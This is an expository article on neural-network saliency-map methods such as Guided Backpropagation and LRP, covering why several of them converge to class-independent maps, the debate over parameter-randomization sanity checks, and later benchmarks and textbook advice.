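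A map that ignores the class can still help locate the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed their maps to a segmentation program and compared the results with the true outlines in 4,276 images. With AlexNet, a hybrid method that uses Guided Backpropagation's rule at the ReLU reached an average overlap of 55.6 percent. The gradient reached 57.1 percent, Deconvnet 48.3 percent, and a blob that was the same for every image 46.3 percent. Someone who checks whether a Guided Backpropagation map finds the dog will often be satisfied, even though the map for "cat" would look much the same.

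### Guided Backpropagation as partial recovery of the image

Nie and colleagues began with a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer of $N$ filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a fully connected output layer. The filters look at small patches $y_j$ of the image, and $v_{ij}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class score. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Guided Backpropagation then sends the following back to patch $j$:

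$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{ij}^{+}\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\;w_i$$

The mask keeps only filters that responded to the patch, and a filter responds when it points at least slightly in the patch's direction. With many filters, the sum divided by $N$ approaches its expected value, and the independence of $v$ and $w$ allows the expectation to be split into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[v^{+}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y_j>0]\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

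The first factor is a positive constant and is the same for every class. The second points along the patch, because the filters' sideways components cancel. Putting the patches back in place gives a copy of the image, whatever class the user asked about. (The length of each patch drops out, so the copy has more even local contrast than the original. The paper's acknowledgements thank Leon Sixt, who later led the 2020 work on matrix products, for finding an error in the proof.)

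For example, suppose the patch is $(1,0)$ and the filters are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Only the first two respond, and their sum is $(2,0)$, twice the patch. The gradient also uses the negative output weights, so it could just as well give $(1,1)-(1,-1)=(0,2)$, which is at right angles to the patch. Over many filters, the positive and negative weights cancel, and the gradient of a random network looks like noise.

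Deconvnet has no ReLU mask, so it also adds filters that point away from the patch. In this small network, it too produces noise. If the network includes max-pooling, the switches usually select filters that responded, which has nearly the same effect as the mask. Deconvnet then recovers the image imperfectly, which may explain the odd textures in its pictures.

The number of filters needed for a good copy of the image depends on the size of the patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three color channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each neuron takes the whole image as input, so a good copy would require an impractical number of neurons. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse copy of a 64-by-64 image than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

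The extension to deep random networks treats the signal that reaches the first layer as independent, zero-mean noise. The argument for trained networks is even less rigorous. Trained filters don't point in all directions, so patches that match none of them, such as plain surfaces, disappear from the copy. To explain why the class doesn't matter, Nie and colleagues argue that backpropagating from any neuron in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 produces nearly the same picture at the input. They support this with histograms of the weights into two randomly chosen neurons, which look alike. But neurons with similar histograms can still be very different, since the weight vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have identical histograms and are opposites.

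Their experiment with partly trained networks is better evidence. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the layers above it random. Once they loaded the trained weights up to the first layer of the last convolutional block, the Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. When they randomized only the first layer, the map became blurry. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on training, but mostly on the training of the lower layers.

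The blurry map conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues' October 2018 finding that the maps didn't change however far down the layers were randomized. In a footnote, Sixt and colleagues attribute the conflict to a bug they confirmed in the 2018 implementation, which kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The claim that the maps don't depend on any of the weights was therefore wrong, and only the narrower claim about the upper layers holds.

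Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, relaxed the assumptions. Their proof for one hidden layer requires random weights that point in every direction equally often, but the weights need not be normally distributed. It covers the z-plus rule as well as Guided Backpropagation. Both rules drop negative terms, which makes the remaining signal more similar to the layer's activations. For deeper networks, they argue that this similarity carries over from each layer to the one below, but note that the one-layer proof can't simply be repeated because the signal and the activations are no longer independent. Their second theorem is meant to fill this gap and assumes that the weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. In VGG-16, they found this nearly true with random weights but less so after training, and the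 trained network's maps resembled the input less.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues took a different approach to the z-plus rule. The shares of relevance that this rule passes down are never negative, and for each layer they form a matrix $Z_l$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$. The saliency map is then a product of these matrices, applied to the relevance $R^{(n)}$ at the output:

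$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\,R^{(n)}$$

Column $j$ of the product of the first $k$ matrices is the map that would result if all the relevance at that level belonged to neuron $j$. If the columns point in different directions, the choice of neuron matters. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces the columns with mixtures of the old ones. The mixing weights are never negative, so the new columns lie within the cone spanned by the old ones, and the cone narrows as more layers are added.

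To prove this, Sixt and colleagues follow the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns, $s_k$. Scale the columns $m_i$ to length 1, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the weights that form two new columns. Then

$$s_{k+1} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(m_i\cdot m_j)}{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)\big(\sum_j b_j\big)} \;\ge\; s_k$$

where $a$ and $b$ belong to the two new columns that are furthest apart. The first inequality holds because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and the second because no pair of old columns has a cosine below $s_k$. Both require non-negative weights. The cosine can thus never fall, and the rest of the proof shows that it rises all the way to 1 except in certain special cases.

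When the cosine reaches 1, all the columns point in the same direction, and the product has rank one. It can be written as $C = c\,\gamma^T$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are two fixed vectors. For any signal $v$ from above,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

The expression in parentheses is a single number that sets the map's overall brightness and sign. The class and the upper layers can change this number but not the pattern $c$. Software normally rescales maps before showing them, so usually only a change in sign is visible.

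The theorem assumes that the matrices have bounded size and approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. The identity matrix shows why the last condition is necessary. It has no negative entries, but its columns are orthogonal and remain so however many times it is multiplied by itself.

Even 2-by-2 matrices show the effect. The table compares the powers of a non-negative matrix with the powers of the same matrix after flipping the sign of one entry.

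| Power | Non-negative matrix | Cosine between columns | Signed matrix | Cosine between columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 0.80 | [[2, −1], [1, 2]] | 0 |
| 2 | [[5, 4], [4, 5]] | 0.976 | [[3, −4], [4, 3]] | 0 |
| 3 | [[14, 13], [13, 14]] | 0.997 | [[2, −11], [11, 2]] | 0 |

Suppose the signal from the upper layers is $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". After three non-negative layers, the two maps are $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$, which would look almost identical as pictures. After three signed layers, they are $(2,11)$ and $(-11,2)$, which are still at right angles because this signed matrix only rotates and scales the signal.

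However, negative entries do not always prevent a product of matrices from converging to rank one. The cosines between the columns of the first three powers of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] are −0.80, −0.976 and −0.997. The columns converge to opposite directions, so the layers above can only flip the sign of the result.

The theorem is about infinite products, so Sixt and colleagues tested whether the effect matters in a network with a limited number of layers by simulating chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. When the matrices were non-negative and half their entries were zero, the product converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns were identical up to rounding error.

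Convolutional layers slow the convergence of the columns, because each filter only mixes neighboring positions. If every filter covered one position, the columns would converge separately at each position, and the upper layers could still make one region of the map brighter than another. Overlapping filters spread the convergence across the image. In ResNet-50, the last block works on a 7-by-7 grid, so a few 3-by-3 filters connect most of it.

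### What Sixt and colleagues measured

To measure convergence directly, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagated both down, and computed the cosine between the results. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images. In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position, so a high value means that the local pattern is fixed, though brightness can still differ between regions.

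On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every modified backpropagation method except DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, although one LRP setting converged less strongly on VGG-16. The basic LRP rule did not converge. Even in a small six-layer network, the z-plus rule's median cosine similarity was within one millionth of 1.

"When Explanations Lie" compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. For the converging methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In a photo with a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z-plus maps for the two animals were practically identical.

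DeepLIFT is a useful test of the explanation. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them influence each other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction without changing the rest of the method, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicts.

Sixt and colleagues also measured some methods that their proof doesn't cover. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices, and Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues for the theory. They couldn't prove that PatternAttribution must converge either, and based their explanation on a single set of learned patterns.

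### How the LRP rules compare

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists failing sanity checks as a common consequence of modifying the backpropagation rule and gives Guided Backpropagation as its example. This generalization is too broad for LRP, whose rules behave very differently from one another.

| LRP rule | Signs in the layer matrices | Rank-one theorem | What Sixt and colleagues found |
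|---|---|---|---|
| Z-plus (alpha 1, beta 0) | Never negative | Applies | Converges, among the fastest |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | Mixed | Does not apply | Converges anyway |
| Alpha 5, beta 4 | Mixed | Does not apply | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50; noisy maps |
| Epsilon, with ε close to 0 | Mixed | Does not apply | Does not converge |
| Gamma | Mixed | Does not apply | Not tested |
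| Basic rule in dense layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Mixed in dense layers | Applies only to the convolutional part, with alpha 1 | Partial improvement on VGG-16, global convergence on ResNet-50 |

The epsilon rule remains sensitive to the upper layers because it is close to gradient times input on ReLU networks, and the gradient keeps its negative terms. The alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 also has negative terms, but in practice they aren't enough to stop the columns from converging. Increasing them further helps but makes the maps noisier.

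The gamma rule is harder to classify. With $\gamma=0$ it is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches z-plus. If a neuron's positive and negative contributions are almost equal in size, $\gamma=1$ makes the negative part half as large as the positive part, the same ratio as alpha 2 and beta 1. This suggests convergence at large $\gamma$ and very little at $\gamma=0.01$, but it is only an inference because the gamma and alpha-beta rules normalize their terms differently. In a simulation by Sixt and colleagues, chains still converged with a moderate amount of negative weight, which is consistent with this inference.

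Mixed rules, which practitioners often use, restore some dependence on the class. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that using the basic rule in the dense layers made the maps respond to randomization. But the convergence began again when the signal reached the convolutional layers, so the upper layers could brighten or dim whole regions without changing the details inside them. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, and the next layer in the backward pass sends the same signal to every position. In that network, the mixed rule didn't prevent global convergence.

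Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes small differences visible, but Sixt and colleagues found that the underlying convergence remained.

### Replies to the theory

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), several of LRP's inventors responded to the randomization test. They cite Sixt and colleagues for the suggestion to discard methods that fail the test, but they don't discuss the rank-one theorem.

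Binder and colleagues argue that if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make it affect the output, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. They illustrated this on VGG-16 with a mixture of the gamma rule and the basic rule, and much of the maps' structure remained after they randomized the upper layers. Their argument is a good reason not to expect randomization to change the maps completely. It doesn't explain why the z-plus rule gives the same map for a cat and a dog in the same photo, because the lower layers respond to both animals and the trained upper layers distinguish between them.

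Zheng and colleagues more directly dispute how widely the theorem applies. They argue that if the upper layers had no influence, any change to them, even deleting weights, should leave the map intact. When they kept only 0.25 percent of the inputs to a dense layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. This shows that the upper layers have some influence. It is less of a problem for Sixt and colleagues, who say that convergence in convolutional layers can be local. Deleting almost all the connections could blank out whole regions of the map without changing the pattern in the rest.

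Zheng and colleagues propose reading these methods' maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for how much each pixel mattered. They don't conclude that people should abandon the methods, and Sixt and colleagues also allow for some legitimate uses. For example, Sixt and colleagues suggest that local, low-level features may be enough for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence for the upper layers to process.

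## Objections to the tests, and how the methods did on other tests

Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues both advised against using attribution methods that fail the parameter randomization test. In 2022, Binder and colleagues objected that people were giving this one test too much weight. Their main evidence was an experiment in which Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly on the randomization test, beat gradient-based methods that do well on it.

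### Guided Backpropagation under occlusion

The experiment was a faithfulness test, which checks whether changing a map's highest-scoring features changes the model's output most. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photos and three image classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each saliency map, they found the 30 patches with the highest average score and replaced them, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy of the photo. The patches were 8 pixels wide in one run and 15 in another. If the network relies on these patches, its confidence in its answer should fall quickly.

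It fell considerably further with Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Yet Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three of these gradient-based methods in the cascade. Binder and colleagues found this surprising because they see the two tests as counterparts, with occlusion gradually damaging the image and the cascade gradually damaging the model.

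The disagreement is less surprising given how this occlusion test works. Blurring a patch removes its edges and texture, and Guided Backpropagation highlights edges. Most ImageNet photos also have one main object, so a map that finds the object regardless of class will usually find the patches that matter for the predicted class. The comparison didn't include a plain edge detector, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from edges alone. Still, the result is evidence that Guided Backpropagation's maps have some use, since for photos with a single object they identified the patches that mattered better than the gradient did.

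Binder and colleagues admit that occlusion has faults too. A photo with blurred patches is unlike anything in the training data, and altering the patches differently would give different results. But they argue that occlusion at least examines the trained model people will use, whereas the randomization tests examine networks with random upper layers, which nobody deploys.

### Why noise gets a good score

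They gave two reasons for the disagreement between the tests. One is the way SSIM measures similarity. For a window $A$ in the original map and the same window $B$ in the map after randomization, the formula is

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{C_1+2\,\bar{A}\,\bar{B}}{C_1+\bar{A}^2+\bar{B}^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\,\text{cov}(A,B)}{C_2+\text{var}(A)+\text{var}(B)}$$

A bar marks the average score in a window, var is the variance, and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the same pixels score high in both windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominators away from zero.

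Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, both variances are 0.04, and $C_2$ is 0.0009. If the two windows are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is $0.0009/0.0809 = 0.011$. If the covariance is 0.02 (a correlation of 0.5), the factor is $0.0409/0.0809 = 0.51$. A method can therefore get a very low SSIM just by producing maps with unrelated scores.

Binder and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Among all maps with given window averages and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, so pure noise gets a nearly perfect score on the randomization test. They proved similar results for Spearman rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between two maps, after scaling both to the same average size. For unrelated maps whose scores average zero, that difference is 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in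 their experiment, which Binder and colleagues considered suspicious. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that its statistics resemble noise. A low similarity after randomization could mean that the method responds to the learned weights, or just that its maps are noisy.

The formula has the opposite effect on smooth maps. If both variances are 0.0001, the second factor is $0.0009/0.0011 = 0.82$ even with zero covariance. This is probably why Grad-CAM's coarse maps kept their high SSIM in the 2018 cascade.

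The noise argument is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It isn't a defense of a method whose maps stay almost the same, because two maps can only have a high SSIM in textured regions if their scores vary together. Binder and colleagues say their results don't contradict the principle that changing the parameters should change the explanation, and they recommend using the similarity score only as a yes/no check of whether randomization has any effect. Guided Backpropagation fails that check for the upper layers, because randomizing them barely changes its maps.

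### What randomizing the top layers leaves in place

The other reason is that the cascade starts at the output. The lower layers keep their trained weights and respond to the image as before until the cascade reaches them.

Consider a neuron in the lowest randomized layer, just above the trained ones. Some of its inputs are strong activations and others are weak, with every strong one at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. The neuron's new weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong inputs together push the neuron up, the probability that the weak ones push it up even more is at most

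$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in each group. With $K=10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3 percent. With nine times as many weak inputs as strong ones, it is about 9 percent. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them low.

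The parts of the image that strongly excite the last trained layer will probably have a large influence on the randomized network too, so a method that follows contributions should highlight them both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues proved that for gradient times input, the alpha-beta rule and Shapley values (a game-theory method for sharing credit), if two inputs feed the same neuron and no other, and both push it up, the one that contributes more gets a score at least as large as the other's.

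This argument applies to the size of the scores but not their sign, since a random weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The paper therefore agrees with Sundararajan and Taly, who had insisted on comparing signed scores. The proof also covers only a single neuron. For whole networks, the paper relies on examples in which the outlines of objects survive randomization.

They found an even clearer case in ResNet-34, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. When they randomized one convolutional layer near the top, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed. When they split the maps into two parts, the part that came through the skip connection was practically the same as before, and it was stronger than the part that came through the randomized layer, which changed a lot. A network's explanation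 should stay much the same if its output does.

This objection is convincing when one layer at a time is randomized in a residual network, but it can't explain the main 2018 results, which used Inception v3, a network without skip connections. It is also less relevant to the full cascade, which eventually randomizes every layer that the skip connections bypass.

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only at pixels that the lower layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections. They concede that these fixes would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would lose its generality. Randomizing from the bottom up might also work better, since it removes the strong activations first.

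Neither of their reasons affects the evidence from Rebuffi et al. and Sixt et al. that Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for different classes, because those comparisons did not change the trained weights.

### Tasks on which trained and random networks should differ

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) had raised a different objection a year earlier in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a single digit, so even a network with random weights may respond to it. The trained network should respond to the digit too, and the two networks' maps would then look alike even if the attribution method were perfect. ImageNet photos, which mostly show one centered object, could have the same problem.

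They put this in the language of causal inference. The task determines which images go into the test and also what the trained network has learned, so it confounds the effect of the network on the map. The remedy is to measure the effect separately for each task and then average:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the last term is the probability that image $x$ comes from that task. The 2018 test is the case where all the tasks are ordinary ones, such as digit recognition.

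They designed new tasks in which the trained network has to use image features that a random network would not be expected to single out. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of each digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. For an intact digit, the Guided Backpropagation map from this network clearly differed from a random network's.

In another task, each image contained a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to identify the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

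The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the first of two groups of classes, so the network had to find the espresso and ignore the baboon. Before the network was trained on this task, its maps highlighted both photos, and so did the maps of a random network. After training, the maps from both methods concentrated on the espresso.

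Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation. Their evidence is a set of example maps, without similarity scores. They also compared trained networks with completely random ones, which differ from them in every layer. Training on the espresso task could have made the lower layers suppress baboons, and Guided Backpropagation does depend on the lower layers. The experiments therefore refute the claim that its maps are independent of the network, which was already in doubt because of the software bug that Sixt and colleagues reported. They don't test the narrower claim that its maps are independent of the upper layers.

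The revised test is also easier to pass, because a method would normally fail only if its maps didn't depend on the network in any task, including the artificial ones. Yona and Greenfeld see this as a weakness of the whole approach, since a test that nearly every method passes doesn't help anyone choose one. They still agree that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model.

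### Images, text and the input multiplier

The 2018 tests used only images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues at Facebook AI repeated them on both images and text. They also measured how much of Integrated Gradients' mixed result came from multiplying by the input, by comparing the usual version with one that leaves out the factor $x - x'$ and keeps only the averaged gradient.

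In the cascade on an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step on, while the maps with it still showed the object. Removing the multiplier also cut SSIM by about half. Signed rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized, which matches the earlier findings. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the digit was visible only in the version with the multiplier. The main figures for these image results use only one photo, and the averages use only ten.

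For text, the experimenters used BERT, a language model they had trained further to recognize positive and negative film reviews. After randomization, the median cosine similarity between the old and new explanations was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the experimenters summed the scores over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in that sum, so the input leaves no visible pattern. In a picture, every pixel keeps its own score, so an outline of a bird can survive.

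Integrated Gradients did badly on images partly because of how people display its maps, and the same formula easily passed on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps with and without the input multiplier. Display doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since neither multiplies by the input in this way. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute those failures to the methods' modified gradients.

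### Attempts to repair the test

Weber and Lapuschkin, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, later helped revise the parameter randomization test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), which they wrote with Hedström and other colleagues, proposes two new versions. The first averages each explanation over several noisy copies of the input before comparing the maps, so that noise in a method's explanations improves its score less.

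The second drops the similarity measure. It randomizes all the weights at once and checks whether the explanation becomes more complex, on the assumption that a random network's explanation should be more disordered than a trained one's. A noise generator would not benefit from this version, because its output is equally disordered before and after randomization.

Both versions keep the principle that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. But the second is a poor way to settle the remaining dispute about Guided Backpropagation, because randomizing every layer at once can't show whether a method ignores only the upper layers.

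### Brain scans with a known answer

All these objections concern the methods that failed, but a method could also pass the tests and still be poor. Later benchmarks give some idea of whether it made sense to replace the methods that failed with those that passed.

The best benchmark would be one where the right answer is known. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, built one from the brain scans of about 45,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They wanted it because two methods had given them contradictory explanations of a network that estimates people's ages from their scans. LRP indicated that the network relied more on the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities) in patients with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad indicated that it relied on them less.

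Siegel and colleagues altered what the network had to predict instead of altering the scans. The volume of the hippocampus, for example, correlates with the size of the ventricles and of the whole brain, so a network could estimate it without using the hippocampus. They extracted the main patterns of variation shared by dozens to hundreds of other brain measurements, then subtracted from the target whatever those patterns could predict. The remainder should depend on the target region.

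They checked this by blanking out the region and retraining the network. When the target was the brightness of the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the share of variation the network could predict fell from 74 percent to zero. They prepared ten such targets, along with "artificial diseases" that combined two regions and a task based on visible lesions in the white matter.

Grad-CAM and LRP, the two most common methods in the study's survey of brain-imaging papers, both did badly. Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse and often missed the target region. LRP highlighted many unrelated regions, especially high-contrast structures such as the ventricles. SmoothGrad consistently found the right region and produced few false positives. The study recommends SmoothGrad, with some smoothing and thresholding of its maps.

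Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad had both done well in the randomization tests, so passing didn't predict which of them would work on brain scans. The results for LRP fit the earlier findings better. The LRP presets that failed here used rules that drop or reduce negative contributions, and such rules tend to converge to a fixed pattern. LRP's basic rule, which amounts to gradient times input, did well.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that these presets suit photos, where finding the object is often enough, but not predicting a quantity, where evidence for a lower value matters as much as evidence for a higher one. They still prefer SmoothGrad to gradient times input, because the latter compares the scan with an all-black image, and black in a brain scan normally means no brain tissue.

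The known answer is less certain than it sounds. Blanking out the region shows that the network needs it, but doesn't rule out that the network also uses other regions. The measurement being predicted has had brain-wide patterns removed, so the network may have to use the rest of the brain to estimate those patterns. Some of the scores outside the region could then be correct. Siegel and colleagues discuss this possibility and reply that medical users mainly want to see the region that relates directly to the target.

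When they ran the same methods on ImageNet photos, the ranking reversed. LRP and Grad-CAM put a large share of their scores on the object, and SmoothGrad put less there. They take this as evidence that people had tuned LRP and Grad-CAM to natural images. Another possible explanation is that the reference answer is less reliable for photos, because it was the outline of the object and nobody had verified that the networks relied on the object rather than its surroundings. A method that highlights objects regardless of the class would also do well on that test.

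### Benchmarks on photos

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also found LRP ahead of SmoothGrad on photos. The paper comes from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and TU Berlin, where several of LRP's inventors work, and from other institutions. It introduces a new variant of LRP, but also compares existing methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, using 565 ImageNet photos with outlined objects. The table gives three of its measures.

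| Method | Share of scores on the object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20 percent (lower is better) | Maximum change after slightly altering the image (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| LRP, alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |

Pixel flipping tests faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and tracking how far the output falls. The gamma rule beats SmoothGrad on all three measures and takes 0.08 seconds per image, compared with 1.12 for SmoothGrad. The alpha-beta rule produces more stable maps than SmoothGrad but otherwise performs about the same, so the choice of rule matters here too.

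Those stable maps also resisted randomization. After every layer of ViT-B/16 had been replaced with random weights, the alpha-beta maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method in the comparison. *Playing the Network Backward* offers a partial defense. It describes a map as the end result of many paths that lead back from the output to the pixels, each with its own probability, and compares the paths instead of the maps. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each path $\zeta$ in the two networks, the distance between them is

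$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}}$$

This measure is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common. In the cascade, it rose sharply at the first randomized layer and then leveled off near the value for completely random networks. The backward calculation therefore depends on the weights even where the saliency map barely does. But users see only the map, and the paper accepts that the maps still fail the test.

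In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about LRP. They compared 17 methods using 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, on photos, medical images and 3D data. For images, they rated LRP and the gradient low on faithfulness, Integrated Gradients high and Grad-CAM average. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, was the most consistent overall. Adding SmoothGrad's averaging to other methods did not substantially improve their faithfulness or robustness.

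Part of the disagreement about LRP probably comes from the settings. Klein and colleagues chose theirs by looking at the maps, and used a different LRP rule for transformers than for convolutional networks. *Playing the Network Backward* searched 2,021 configurations of the various methods and picked the best ones on a separate set of images. A study that uses one or two measures can also favor a method by accident. For methods such as gradient times input and DeepLIFT, Klein and colleagues found that different measures of the same quality agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27 percent of cases.

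Guided Backpropagation did better in this benchmark than its reputation suggests. For 3D point clouds, it had the second-best average rank of 14 methods across 11 faithfulness measures, although the measures disagreed widely. Klein and colleagues also reviewed 18 earlier studies, whose findings on Grad-CAM conflicted. In their own tests, Grad-CAM's maps were robust on ordinary images but coarse and unfocused on 3D medical scans, so they advised against using it for those scans. A year later, Siegel and colleagues found the same weakness in brain scans.

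## What surveys, textbooks and guidelines advise

Most people who want to explain a network's predictions take advice from a textbook or a survey of their own field, which covers each method in a few sentences. Since 2018, several of these texts have warned against Guided Backpropagation, citing the randomization tests. They have seldom used the tests to recommend a method. When they favor one, they usually cite its convenience or, more recently, benchmark results.

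### Before October 2018

There were already reasons to advise against Guided Backpropagation. One came with Integrated Gradients in March 2017. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. They argued that Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation violate this axiom. A very small network shows how:

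$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The output is 2 for the input $(3,1)$ and 3 for the baseline $(3,0)$, so the second feature affects the output. But the signal that reaches its ReLU on the backward pass is −1. Both methods discard negative signals, so they give the feature a score of zero. Integrated Gradients gives it −1, which is the difference in output.

Another reason was class specificity, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found in 2016 in Grad-CAM but not in Guided Backpropagation. But both arguments came from the inventors of rival methods, and Selvaraju and colleagues still used Guided Backpropagation as part of Guided Grad-CAM.

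In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial published in early 2018, Montavon, Samek and Müller, three of LRP's inventors, preferred LRP to the gradient. They argued that the gradient shows what would make a picture look more or less like a car, whereas LRP shows what makes it a car. They suggested the z-plus rule as the default, and the alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 if the maps were too diffuse. However, the gradient later passed the parameter randomization test, while the z-plus rule failed it.

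### From 2019 to 2022

The tests did not immediately change the advice in applied fields. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, May 2020) described 14 backpropagation-based methods in a table with a short comment on each. The only drawback listed for Guided Backpropagation was that it works only on convolutional networks with ReLUs. The table described the gradient as the simplest approach but usually not the most effective. A reader choosing between the two from this table would probably have picked Guided Backpropagation.

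The table lists attribution methods neutrally, but Singh and colleagues treat occlusion as the benchmark for judging them, because it directly measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. They cite sensitivity-n, a measure on which occlusion did best. It is computed by removing sets of $n$ features and correlating the change in output with the sum of the features' scores.

For practical purposes, however, they consider a map's match with a human expert's expectations more relevant. They want ratings by experts in the field to be a critical part of developing explainable systems, but acknowledge that such ratings could favor a map that meets expectations over one that explains the model. In the bone X-ray example from 2018, experts could not have used such ratings to distinguish the trained network from the random one.

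Christoph Molnar gives the tests much more attention in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a free online textbook. In the second edition (2022), he reports which methods passed and which failed, but he does not recommend the ones that passed. He finds the evaluation of saliency maps unsatisfactory in general, and would rather researchers scrutinize how they evaluate existing methods than invent new ones.

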